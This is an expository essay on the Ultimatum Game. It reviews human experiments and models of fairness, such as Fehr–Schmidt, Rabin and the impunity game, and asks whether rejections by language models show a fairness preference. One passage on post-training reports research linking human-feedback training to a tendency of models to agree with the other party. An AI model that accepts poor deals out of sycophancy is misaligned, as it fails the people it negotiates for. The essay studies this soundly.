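# Can the human Ultimatum Game record test language-model negotiators for fairness?

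## The game, the human results and the models being tested

The Ultimatum Game is a bargaining experiment in which two people divide a sum of money by a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Economists in Germany first ran it in 1979, and it has become one of the most common experiments in economics and psychology, largely because people turn down free money when their share looks too small, which simple self-interest rules out. Many researchers take these refusals as evidence that people care about fairness. In recent years researchers have also had the game played by large language models, the systems behind chatbots and behind software agents that now bargain for people and firms. Some of them take a model's refusal as evidence that it cares about fairness too. Whether that inference is justified depends partly on what the human results establish and partly on how a model comes to output the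 word "reject".

### The rules and the self-interested prediction

One player, the proposer, receives a sum and offers part of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, both take the proposed shares; if not, both get nothing. They play a single round without haggling, and in the standard version neither knows who the other is.

Suppose the proposer offers the responder $3 out of $10. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $7. If the responder rejects the offer, the full $10 goes back to the experimenter, so rejecting costs the responder $3 and the proposer $7. Güth and Kocher (2013) give the general form in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. The proposer splits a pie *p* into *x* for themselves and *y* for the responder, with *x* + *y* = *p*. The responder then sets δ to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) but can't change the split, and the players earn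 δ*x* and δ*y*.

Game theorists predict the outcome by backward induction, which means solving the last move first. Assume that each player wants only money and knows that the other does too. The responder, facing any positive *y*, compares it with zero and accepts, even if *y* is one cent. The proposer foresees this, so an offer of one cent leaves $9.99, an offer of two cents leaves $9.98, and nothing speaks for going higher. The prediction is the smallest possible offer, always accepted. (At an offer of exactly zero the responder loses nothing either way, and the theory leaves the choice open.)

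Nash equilibrium is a weaker standard of rational play than backward induction, and it allows nearly any split. It requires only that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If a responder's policy is to refuse anything under $4, the proposer does best to offer $4, and the responder loses nothing by the policy because no offer has to be refused. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because a responder who cares only about money would not carry out the threat to refuse. Generous offers can therefore fit a Nash equilibrium, whereas a responder who turns down $2 has carried out the threat and lost money by it. For this reason Güth and Kocher find generous offers less troubling for game theory than rejections.

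### What people do

Werner Güth funded the first ultimatum game experiment with just 1,000 German marks, which he obtained at a 1977 workshop for game theorists and social psychologists. Two students helped run the sessions, which van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) date to the autumn of 1979 in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) published the results three years later in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*.

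Twenty-one pairs of first-time players divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. According to the economist Armin Falk's lecture notes, *Bargaining experiments*, the average offer was 37% of the sum, and seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half. One responder rejected 1.20 marks out of 4. When the players returned a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers. Experience had moved the proposers towards the theoretical prediction, but they remained far from it.

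The same paper contains a second game that few people remember. As van Damme and colleagues describe it, the proposer sorts five black and nine white chips into two piles, the responder takes one pile, and the proposer keeps the other. Every chip is worth 2 to the proposer, but a black chip is worth 2 to the responder and a white chip 1. A selfish proposer separates the colours, the responder takes the black pile for 10, and the proposer collects 18. A resentful responder could take the white pile instead, giving up one unit to cut the proposer's earnings from 18 to 10. Although punishment requires so small a sacrifice, the selfish prediction was much more accurate than in the plain Ultimatum Game. Van Damme's explanation is that the unfairness takes some calculation to see, whereas in the Ultimatum Game it is obvious. If that is right, rejection depends on how easily responders can see the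 inequality as well as on the payoffs.

In *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The median amount to be divided was $10. Proposers offered 40.4% on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. An equal split is the most common single offer, a finding Güth and Kocher call extremely robust. Responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%. The acceptance rate falls for lower offers and quickly approaches zero for those under 20%.

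The overall rejection rate is low compared with that last figure because few proposers risk a very low offer. In a table that Falk compiled from several paid experiments, only 3.8% of 875 offers were below 20% of the pie, while 71% were between 40% and 50%. Ordinary play therefore produces few responses to very low offers. Many experimenters address this by asking each responder in advance for a minimum acceptable offer, the smallest share they would take. But the method itself affects rejection rates, which Oosterbeek and colleagues found were about 13 percentage points higher when experimenters used it than when responders answered an actual offer.

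Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that responders attend much more to their share than to the cash amount. Increasing the amount being divided by 48% lowered the rejection rate only as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point. This is hard to explain if responders reject $2 simply because it is too little to bother about. Rejection can still be rational, because game theory lets players value whatever they like. Güth and Kocher stress that the rejections refute only the narrower assumption that people always maximise their own money.

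### The Dictator Game

Offers are harder to interpret than rejections, because a purely selfish proposer who expects low offers to be refused will also offer a lot. Suppose responders always accept $5 and accept $2 half the time. Offering $2 then earns the proposer $4 on average (a one-half chance of $8), while offering $5 earns a certain $5. Güth and Kocher report that, given how often people actually reject offers, the most profitable offer is either an equal split or around 40%, which is about what proposers offer.

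The Dictator Game separates the two motives by removing the responder's power to reject the proposer's division of the money. Offers are lower than in the Ultimatum Game, so fairness alone does not explain Ultimatum Game offers. The meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations* compares 96 results from the Ultimatum Game with 144 from the Dictator Game and finds average offers of 41.5% and 25.3%. Corrected for publication bias, the estimates are 42.6% and 30.6%. The study calls the difference a "strategic gift", money that the proposer gives up to avoid a rejection. The estimated gap is 6 percentage points in places at the lowest level of economic development in the data, which is not statistically significant, and nearly 18 points in those at the highest.

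Part of what looks like generosity in the Ultimatum Game is therefore prudence, at least in richer countries, and an offer of half does not show that a model cares about the other player. The comparison with the Dictator Game does not affect the evidence from rejections, because nobody in that game can reject an offer. Rejections are the main evidence for fairness in both people and models.

### How a language model comes to play

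A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable settings. Its developers train it on a vast amount of text, adjusting the settings so that it gets better at predicting how a passage continues. The text includes economics papers and textbooks, along with much ordinary talk about sharing, greed and who deserves what. At this stage the program only continues the text it receives. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback the dominant method. In this method, people compare the model's replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The paper cites research linking the method to a tendency to agree with the other party in a conversation. A model with that tendency might accept a poor offer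 for reasons that have little to do with the split.

Users reach the finished model through a prompt, the text to which it responds. For each next word, or piece of a word, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software draws one. A setting called the sampling temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities as they stand. At another temperature *T* it raises each of them to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Take a model that gives "accept" a probability of 70% and "reject" 30%. At temperature 0.5 it will reject about 16% of the time, at temperature 2 about 40%, and as the temperature approaches zero it will never reject at all. The prompt and the model are identical in every case, so a published rejection rate means little without the temperature. (Many recent models also generate a stretch of reasoning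 before they answer, and the final word then depends on how that reasoning happened to run.)

A model's rejection rate also means something different from a human one. A 30% rejection rate among people offered $2 describes a population in which some would probably always refuse and others never would. If one model rejects the offer in 30 of 100 runs, the rate describes variation in a single system's output, because repeating a prompt does not add participants.

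A one-paragraph prompt is enough to make a model play. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), the model playing the responder is told that it is in an experiment called the Ultimatum Game and that another participant has received 100 tokens. The tokens are play money, but the prompt describes them as having "real monetary value". It also gives the proposer's offer and what each player will receive if the responder accepts or rejects it. The model then chooses between "Accept" and "Reject". Other experimenters ask for a number, either an offer or a minimum acceptable offer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) presents its models with a range of unfair splits, using pots of different sizes, and records whether they accept each one.

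The model receives no money, whatever the prompt promises. The human averages come from paid play, because both meta-analyses left out experiments without real stakes. Payment can make a large difference to how people play. In a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, which Falk summarises, offers were much closer to zero in the Dictator Game than in the Ultimatum Game when the money was real. When the questions were hypothetical, this difference disappeared. A model's answers are also hypothetical unless something in its situation gives the outcome consequences for it.

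### From the same choice to the same motive

A fairness preference here means a stable disposition to give up payoff for a fairer split or fairer treatment. It has to hold across situations that differ in wording but raise the same issue, so one refusal of $2 cannot establish it. The disposition might come from inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs as such, or from something else.

A model could produce the same refusal by imitation, in at least three ways. In recall, it repeats published results or textbook statements about the game from its training data. Güth and Kocher counted more than 24,000 Google Scholar hits for "ultimatum bargaining" in 2013, and a prompt that names the game, like the one above, could easily cue such material. In norm imitation, the model reproduces how people generally behave or speak about sharing, without drawing on any particular experiment. In role-play,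 it chooses as a character described or implied by the prompt would. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* deliberately induces role-play in one condition by giving the model an altruistic, fairness-minded persona.

Even if a model rejects low offers as people do, the inference that it has a fairness preference rests on two weak premises. Researchers are tempted to reason that people reject low offers because they care about fairness, so models that do the same must have a fairness preference too. Albayaydh and Zhao come close to this argument when they summarise earlier studies as finding that models, "like humans, exhibit fairness concerns", and reject low offers unless told to act as pure maximisers. They add that the match with human behaviour varies by model and prompt, so researchers need to check it for each combination.

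*Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) states without reservation that rejections show people care about relative shares and justice. Van Damme, looking back over three decades of experiments, was less sure and still asked, "What is really explaining these results?" People could also refuse an offer out of anger at the proposer, or out of habits formed in dealings with people they will meet again.

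The other premise, usually unstated, is that the same choice has the same cause in a model as in a person. Even the study that makes such confident claims about people disputes this, holding that a machine's rejection does not enforce a norm and so lacks the social meaning of a human one. *Sparks of Rationality* gives a more concrete reason for doubt. In people, sadness and disgust raise the rejection rate, and most of the models tested shifted in the same direction after the researchers induced those emotions through text. The players of 1979 had no literature on the game to draw on, but the paper suggests that the models may have matched the human pattern because descriptions of it are common in their training data.

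## The view that rejecting a low offer shows a preference for fairness

Researchers who think rejections show a preference for fairness argue mainly by ruling out other motives. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 loses $2. The responder moves last, so the refusal can't be a gamble on what someone else will do. The players are anonymous and play a single round, so the responder can't build a reputation for toughness or profit later from teaching the proposer a lesson. The most likely remaining reason is that the responder objects to the split, or to the proposer for choosing it.

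This argument would be much weaker if people refused only small sums. Its defenders therefore emphasize experiments in poorer countries, where researchers could afford stakes worth weeks or months of income. Some responders still refused offers at those stakes.

The view doesn't require everyone to be fair-minded. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999), which gave the view its best-known mathematical form, assumes that everyone chooses rationally, but that some people care only about money while others also dislike unequal payoffs.

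### The Fehr–Schmidt model

For two players, Fehr and Schmidt write a person's utility (how good an outcome is by that person's own lights) as

*U* = *own* − α × max(*other* − *own*, 0) − β × max(*own* − *other*, 0)

where *own* and *other* are the two money payoffs. The first "max" term is zero unless the other player has more, and the second is zero unless the other player has less, so at most one of them applies at a time. The number α measures how much the person minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. Someone with both at zero is the selfish player of the textbooks.

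Suppose a responder with α = 1 is offered $2 out of $10. Accepting leaves the responder $6 behind the proposer, for a utility of 2 − 6 = −4. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and no gap between them, for a utility of 0, so the responder rejects the offer.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α. They base this on a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, in which participants ranked pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person. Participants strongly disliked earning less than the other person, and many also disliked earning more, but less strongly. Fehr and Schmidt also restrict β to between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, they would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. They set no upper limit on α.

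The view also assumes that people compare an offer with an equal split. Fehr and Schmidt defend this assumption for the laboratory, where participants arrive as equals, know nothing about one another and receive their roles at random. Outside the laboratory, they treat the point of comparison as an empirical question.

The responder's threshold follows in a few steps. Let the sum be 1 and the responder's share *s*, with *s* below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − *s*, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) and rejecting is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts if

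*s* − α(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0

Collecting the terms in *s* gives *s*(1 + 2α) ≥ α, and so

*s* ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

A responder with α = 0.5 rejects any offer below 25%. The threshold rises to about 33% with α = 1 and 40% with α = 2. It stays under 50% for any α, so the model implies that everybody accepts an equal split. The model also implies that quite mild feelings lead to refusals, since someone with an α of one third rejects offers below 20%.

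Researchers can also use the formula to calculate α from a responder's minimum acceptable offer. If that minimum is a share *t*, then α = *t*/(1 − 2*t*), so a minimum of 30% corresponds to α = 0.75. A single decision gives only a bound on α, which is above 0.75 if the responder refuses 30% and at most 0.75 if they accept it.

Rejections become rarer as offers approach half because punishing the proposer becomes more expensive. A responder who refuses 20% of the pie destroys four dollars of the proposer's money for every dollar they give up. At 40%, each dollar given up destroys only $1.50, so a responder would reject the offer only if they strongly disliked getting less than the proposer (α above 2).

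The model implies that responders always accept offers above one half, because refusing would remove the inequality only by destroying a sum that is mostly theirs. Responders in Papua New Guinea often refused such offers. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* suggests that they either disliked inequality even in their own favour or did not want the social debt of a large gift. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, because a responder would need a β above 3 to refuse 60% for the sake of equality, and Fehr and Schmidt consider even 1 implausible. The social debt is easier to believe, and it has little to do with how unequal the split is.

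### Why offers reveal less than rejections

Under the same utility function, a generous offer reveals little about the proposer's motive. A proposer who raises an offer by one cent loses a cent and narrows the gap by two cents, which is worth doing for its own sake only if 2β is greater than 1. Proposers with β above one half therefore offer an equal split out of something like guilt, and would do so even if the responder could not refuse.

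Proposers with β below one half want to keep as much as they can, but they have to meet the responder's threshold. If such a proposer, even a completely selfish one, knows that the responder has α = 2, the best offer is 40%. A proposer who doesn't know the responder's α may well offer more to be safe, so an offer of 45% can come from guilt or from fear of rejection.

The Dictator Game removes the fear of rejection, but the model does not fit that game well. Because its terms are linear, it predicts that people with β below one half give nothing and people with β above one half give half. Only people with β of exactly one half might give an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt concede that some dictators behave as if their dislike of being ahead were not linear. In *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, Rotemberg objects to the parameter values the model needs. He proposes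 instead that people become angry at anyone who shows less than a minimum of altruism, and argues that this explains the large number of even splits with more plausible parameters.

Rejections don't have this ambiguity. A rejection shows that the responder valued something more than the money. The number α measures how much the responder valued it, but the threshold formula would be the same whether the responder gave up the money to reduce inequality or to hurt a greedy stranger.

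### The same people in a market

Any theory of fairness also has to explain why people accept very lopsided outcomes when they compete. Roth and colleagues ran a market version of the game in four countries in 1991. Nine proposers made offers at the same time, and a single responder could accept or reject the highest. Within five or six rounds, competition had driven the best offers up to practically the whole sum. Güth, Marchand and Rulliere reversed the arrangement in 1997, with several responders facing one proposer and a random draw among those who accepted. By the fifth and last round, responders demanded less than 5% of the sum on average, and 71% of them demanded nothing. The average offer had fallen to 15%.

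Fehr and Schmidt show that the taste for fairness could be just as strong when responders compete as it is in the two-player game. In the two-player game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing, so the responder can always make the payoffs equal. When another responder is willing to accept, a refusal can't do this, because the proposer will still take most of the money and the refuser will get none of it. Even someone who hates inequality then does best to accept a poor offer.

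Competition lowers the smallest offer a responder will accept, even when every other responder refuses. A responder with α = 1 who doesn't mind being ahead refuses anything under 33% when alone with a proposer. With four other responders, all of whom refuse, the threshold drops to 14%, because the model averages a person's disadvantage over all the other players. Only one of the five others, the proposer, would be ahead of a responder who accepts, so the gap counts for a fifth as much as it does between two players.

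On this view, people reject low offers to reduce the gap between their payoff and the proposer's, so they should stop rejecting them when doing so cannot reduce the gap. The market experiments fit this prediction, but they also fit the theory that everyone is selfish. Some people still reject offers in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps the money either way, and this does not fit the prediction.

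### Outcomes and intentions

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a rival model in 2000, in which people care about their own payoff and their share of the total. For a given payoff, they are most content when that share is the average one. If three people receive $10, $5 and $0, the person with $5 has exactly a third of the total, so in this model that person doesn't mind the inequality. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the same person minds being behind one player and ahead of the other. This difference disappears with only two players, and in both models the responder dislikes receiving less than half.

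Both models also define inequity aversion in a strict sense, in which only payoffs matter and not whether the proposer is to blame for them. They predict that a responder who would refuse $2 from a greedy proposer would also refuse it from a proposer who had no choice, or if a machine drew the number at random.

Matthew Rabin had already built a model around blame in 1993. In it, people want to be kind to those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, a motive that economists call intention-based reciprocity. Rabin judges kindness by what the other person could have done. He takes the best and worst payoffs that the proposer could efficiently have given the responder, treats the midpoint as the fair amount, and scores the actual choice by how far it falls above or below that midpoint. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter, but they left them out because modelling them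 requires payoffs that depend on players' beliefs, which makes the analysis much harder, and because Rabin's version covers only two players who choose simultaneously, so it couldn't have handled the market experiments.

Experimenters can separate the two ideas by keeping the split fixed and changing how it came about. In 1995, Sally Blount asked people for the smallest share of $10 they would accept. She told some that the offer would come from another participant, who would keep the rest, and others that it would come from a third party with nothing to gain or from a random draw by a computer. The average minimum was about $2.90 with the self-interested proposer, $2.10 with the neutral third party and $1.20 with the random draw.

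In Fehr–Schmidt terms, a responder who demands $2.90 has an α of about 0.7, and one who demands $1.20 has an α of about 0.16. The possible payoffs were the same in both cases, so a model based on payoffs alone cannot explain the drop. Blame appears to account for more than half of the demand. But people still turned down some money when the offer was drawn at random and nobody was to blame, as they would if they disliked inequality itself.

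Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) used a neater design in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*. Their proposers chose between two fixed divisions of 10 points. One was always 8–2, with 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and the other changed from game to game. Responders stated in advance whether they would accept each division, so each responder answered the same 8–2 offer alongside four different alternatives. The table also shows the score Rabin's formula gives the 8–2 offer when the proposer expects the responder to accept either division.

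| Alternative to 8–2 | Responders who rejected 8–2 | Rabin's kindness score |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% | −0.5 |
| 2–8 | 27% | −0.5 |
| 8–2 (no real choice) | 18% | 0 |
| 10–0 | 9% | +0.5 |

Responders were about five times as likely to refuse 2 points when the proposer had passed over an equal split as when the proposer's only alternative was to offer nothing. If only payoffs mattered, all four rejection rates would be the same. Falk and colleagues conclude that models based only on the distribution of money cannot fully capture this kind of retaliation.

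Intentions alone don't explain the figures either. The 18% who refused when the proposer had no real choice had no reason to blame the proposer, and a responder with Rabin's preferences would have accepted. Rabin's formula also gives the same score to a proposer who passed over 5–5 and to one who passed over 2–8, but participants rejected the offer noticeably less often in the second case. That seems reasonable, since few people would expect a stranger to choose 2 points over 8. In the working-paper version, *On the Nature of Fair Behaviour*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher therefore favour models that combine fairness intentions with preferences about the distribution.

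These results also show that an estimated α depends on the situation as well as the person. A responder with α above one third would refuse the 8–2 offer. By that measure, 18% of the participants had such an α when the proposer had no choice, and 44% of the same participants did when an equal split was available. Researchers therefore cannot apply the estimate unchanged to another game.

### When the stakes are large

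Sceptics long suspected that people reject low offers because laboratory sums are trivial. The economist Lester Telser expressed this in terms of the law of demand, arguing that fairness costs more when stakes are higher, so people should choose less of it. In 1996, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith compared $10 and $100 games in the United States and found no significant difference in offers. Testing much higher stakes there was too expensive.

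For *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron went to Yogyakarta, Indonesia, in 1994 and had students divide up to 200,000 rupiah, about three times what the average participant spent in a month. The first round was always for 5,000 rupiah. In the second, each proposer faced a new responder, and the stake was 5,000, 40,000 or 200,000 rupiah. Cameron also asked responders to write down what they would receive if they accepted, and she left out those who answered wrongly, which makes confusion a less likely explanation for the refusals.

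Offers hardly changed with the stakes. In the second round, responders accepted 69% of offers at the lowest stake and 90% at the highest. When offers were the same size, responders were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept at the highest stake. The evidence for this difference is modest, because it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test and a joint test across all three stakes is not significant. Some responders still rejected large amounts, including one student who turned down 41,000 rupiah, about 20% of the sum and roughly what he spent in a month.

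Cameron also ran a version with imaginary money. Its responders were 26 percentage points more likely to refuse the same share than responders playing for real money in the first round. Multiplying the imaginary stakes by forty made no significant difference to their answers. A language model loses nothing by refusing, so these hypothetical games are arguably a closer comparison for its answers than the paid ones, and a refusal in them is weak evidence of any preference.

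Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, worded their instructions to encourage very low offers, because proposers rarely make them. They recruited 916 people in villages in north-east India and set the sum to be split at 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, give the range as $0.41 to $410, or 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages.

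Responders became less likely to reject the same proportional offer as the stakes rose, and Andersen and colleagues report that rejection rates approached zero. According to the blog summary *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders rejected more than a quarter of offers at 2,000 rupees, about a month's income, but one of 24 at the highest stake of 20,000 rupees, around a year's income. With only 24 decisions, the true rejection rate at that stake could be as high as about 20%. The decline is still clear, especially since proposers offered smaller shares at higher stakes.

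This doesn't necessarily contradict the many studies that found little effect from larger sums. Oosterbeek and colleagues' pooled estimate is that a 48% larger sum lowers rejections as much as one extra percentage point of share, an effect too small to notice between $10 and $30. Andersen's top stake was a thousand times the bottom one, or about eighteen successive increases of 48%. If the same rate held throughout, responders would treat 20% of the largest sum about as they treat 38% of the smallest, an offer people seldom refuse.

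In *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) combined experiments that varied real stakes, with 3,233 participants in all, to test whether stakes affect offers. Across 13 comparisons in the Ultimatum Game, offers were higher at low stakes by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the Dictator Game the difference was 0.14, small but statistically significant. They suggest that proposers in the Ultimatum Game are reluctant to gamble with a large sum, and that this caution would offset any temptation to keep more of it. They state that their results concern offers and leave open whether high stakes make responders less willing to refuse. Their near-zero estimate therefore doesn't rebut Andersen's main finding.

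The decline in rejections at higher stakes is a problem for the Fehr–Schmidt formula, though less of one for the fairness reading in general. If the sum is a thousand times larger, the responder's money and the gap between the two players' shares both grow a thousandfold, so the rejection threshold stays at α/(1 + 2α). Under the formula, a person who refuses 20% of 20 rupees should also refuse 20% of 20,000 rupees. Fehr and Schmidt chose the linear form for simplicity and said at the time that it might not be fully realistic.

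The other two models allow for the decline. Rabin's kindness scores have fixed limits, so the satisfaction of retaliating is limited too, and a large enough sum of money outweighs it. A simple version of Bolton and Ockenfels's model also predicts a decline. It subtracts from the responder's money a penalty that depends only on the responder's share and grows with the square of the share's distance from one half. If the penalty is just large enough to make someone demand 25% of $10, the same person will accept about 7% of $100. People's willingness to give up fairness for a year's income is what we would expect if they value both fairness and money, but it rules out the idea that they refuse low offers on principle, however much money is at stake.

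### The pattern that supports the fairness reading

A program with no preference for fairness could roughly reproduce average human play in an ordinary Ultimatum Game by refusing every offer below 30%. But it would refuse an 8–2 split whatever other splits the proposer could have offered, whether the offer came from a person or a computer, and whether the stake was an hour's wages or a year's. Human responders adjust to all of these circumstances, and the case that they have a preference for fairness rests much more on those adjustments than on how often they refuse.

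Some of the adjustments are stronger evidence than others. People refuse less when the money is large, which shows that they consider what they would lose, as people with nearly any motive would. Selfish people would also accept poor offers under competition. The experiments of Blount and of Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher are stronger evidence because the responder faces the same choice in every condition, such as taking 2 points or leaving both players with none. A concern for fair treatment gives responders a reason to answer differently depending on what the proposer could have offered instead, but self-interest does not. Some responders still refuse when nobody is to blame for the offer, which suggests a concern for fair shares as well.

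Researchers who put the same question to a language model should therefore keep the share offered constant. If a model rejected 8–2 in 44% of runs whatever the proposer's alternative, it would match the human figure for one game but show none of the sensitivity to alternatives that makes that figure interesting. The model would be much closer to the human evidence if its rejections fell when the proposer had no better option, fell again when the only other option was worse, and still occurred when a random draw set the split.

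## The view that human rejections have other causes

Critics of the fairness reading agree that a responder who refuses $2 gives up the money for a reason, but they disagree with its defenders, and with one another, about what the reason is. The responder may want to keep their self-respect, make the proposer lose money, or protest. The refusal could also be a habit that is useful outside the game, or a local custom.

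### Pride and the refusal of low status

In the impunity game, a responder can turn down $2 out of $10, but the proposer keeps $8 regardless. Refusing costs the responder $2 and widens the gap between the players from $6 to $8. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, where α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, refusing lowers utility from 2 − 6α to −8α. The loss is 2 + 2α, so the people who most dislike being behind have the most reason to accept. Reciprocity can't explain a refusal either, because refusing doesn't punish the proposer.

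Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) that 30–40% of responders rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, where rejection does not reduce the proposer's payoff, compared with 60–70% in the Ultimatum Game. The rate was similar in a private version of the impunity game, where a rejection could not convey the responder's anger to the proposer. They suggest that anger or moral disgust makes people disregard the immediate consequences of their actions. In their view, this keeps people's behaviour consistent, which preserves their integrity and, over time, earns them a reputation for not giving way.

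Yamagishi's group then tested whether people who reject unfair offers are also kinder than others, as they should be if a preference for fairness causes both. In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence* (2012), participants also played the Dictator Game, a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma. Their tendency to reject unfair offers did not correlate with how generously or cooperatively they behaved in the other games. Questionnaire answers suggested that those who rejected offers did so to avoid having an inferior status imposed on them.

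Two other studies fit this account, in which a proud responder objects to being treated badly but need not care whether anyone else is treated well. Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (*I'm Worth More than That*, 2010) found that people with a positive disposition rejected more unfair offers, and suggested that such people think they deserve better. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (*Is costly punishment altruistic?*, 2016) found that people who had shown extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory rejected offers no more often than a control group.

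Defenders of the fairness reading dispute how common these refusals are. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) had real proposers choose between a 50–50 and an 80–20 split without knowing whether they were playing the Ultimatum Game or the impunity game. Responders therefore had no reason to expect unfair offers more often in one game than in the other. They rejected 33.3% of the unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game and only 6.5% in the impunity game.

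Buskens and colleagues criticise Yamagishi's designs for showing some responders only unfair offers, or a preset number of them, which may have made participants doubt that their choices affected a real proposer's earnings. Yamagishi had attributed an earlier finding of very few rejections in the impunity game to instructions that avoided the words "accept" and "reject". Buskens's team used those words and still found few rejections. But their own design may have lowered the rate, because each responder played both games 24 times in alternating blocks, which makes it hard to overlook that a refusal hurts the proposer only in the Ultimatum Game.

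By these figures, between a fifth and a half of the usual rejection rate remains when rejecting can't affect the proposer. Other experiments also find that rejections become less common but don't disappear. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* reports a private rejection rate well above zero and a higher public rate. Inequity aversion and reciprocity can explain the rejections that disappear in the impunity game, but not the ones that remain.

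### Spite

A spiteful responder wants the proposer to have less, and so would willingly give up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8. In the Ultimatum Game this motive is hard to tell from a dislike of unfairness, since both lead people to refuse low offers. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, separated the two by having the same people play the Dictator Game as well. Someone who cares about fairness should give half as dictator, while a spiteful person should give nothing. A purely selfish person would also give nothing, but would accept any positive offer as responder.

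The experiment was run with 754 adults, a representative sample of a city's population, and again with 623 first-year university students. The sum was €20, and responders stated in advance which offers they would accept. The analysis concerns the 45% of adults and 19% of students who refused every unequal offer, even €8.

| | City adults | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Refused every offer below half | 45% | 19% |
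| Of these, gave half as dictator | 70% | 72% |
| Of these, gave nothing as dictator | 17% | 15% |

People who gave either nothing or an equal share in the Dictator Game were more likely to refuse unequal offers than people who gave something in between. Brañas-Garza and colleagues conclude that two different kinds of people punish low offers, the fair-minded and the spiteful. Their figures are also the best available evidence for the fairness reading, since most of those who refused had shared equally when they were free to keep everything, and these fair punishers outnumbered the spiteful ones by more than four to one.

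Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017) found a much larger spiteful share with a different test in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*. They studied 453 people from the Tokyo suburbs, who also watched a dictator divide money with someone else and could pay to punish the dictator. Each yen an observer spent took four from the dictator. Of the 263 people who had rejected at least one unfair offer made to themselves, 144 also paid to punish a dictator who had been unfair to a stranger, and 119 did not. In seven other games, the 144 who paid were clearly more prosocial than average, and the 119 who did not were clearly less prosocial than average.

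This explains the missing correlation of 2012. Taken together, the people who rejected offers were no kinder than those who accepted them, because the two groups cancelled out. It doesn't follow that 45% of them were spiteful. Somebody who resents being cheated, but sees no reason to pay for a stranger's quarrel, would also fall into the second group. That person might be selfish in other games without taking any pleasure in the proposer's loss. (The second group did say that they would be more satisfied than the others with exploiting a cooperative partner, which counts somewhat in favour of the harsher description.)

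The Fehr–Schmidt formula can't show whether a responder refuses a low offer out of fairness. It would assign a negative β to a spiteful person, who enjoys being ahead, and a positive β to a fair-minded one. But only α affects whether a responder refuses a low offer, and a high α can come from a sense of justice or from envy.

### Moral concerns

*Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, October 2025) proposes a single model for both kinds of punisher. It adds a moral term to the Fehr–Schmidt formula, in the spirit of Kant's rule that one should act only as one could want everyone to act. In the model, people choose an offer and a rejection threshold before learning which role they will have, and give some weight to what they would earn if the other player had made the same choices. Someone who offers $3 but refuses anything under $4 would earn nothing against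 a copy of themselves, so a person with moral concerns tries to avoid demanding more than they would give.

The weight on this imagined outcome is κ, which runs from 0 to 1, and the person's actual payoff gets the remaining 1 − κ. If money has the same value at every level, a responder offered a share *s* below one half accepts when

(1 − κ)*s* − α(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0

which gives a threshold of

*s* ≥ α / (1 − κ + 2α)

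as long as the person's own offer is at least that high. With κ = 0, this is the Fehr–Schmidt threshold from before. With α = 0 the threshold is zero for any κ below 1, so moral concern on its own never makes a person refuse money. With α = 0.5, the threshold rises from 25% at κ = 0 to about 31% at κ = 0.4. Moral concern amplifies an existing dislike of being behind because it lowers the weight on the money at stake and leaves the dislike at full strength.

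On this account, the fair punishers in the Spanish data have a strong moral concern and mildly dislike being behind, while the spiteful punishers have a weaker moral concern and strongly dislike being behind. The model also fits two earlier findings, by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov and by Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, that people who score higher on measures of norm-following or morality demand more as responders.

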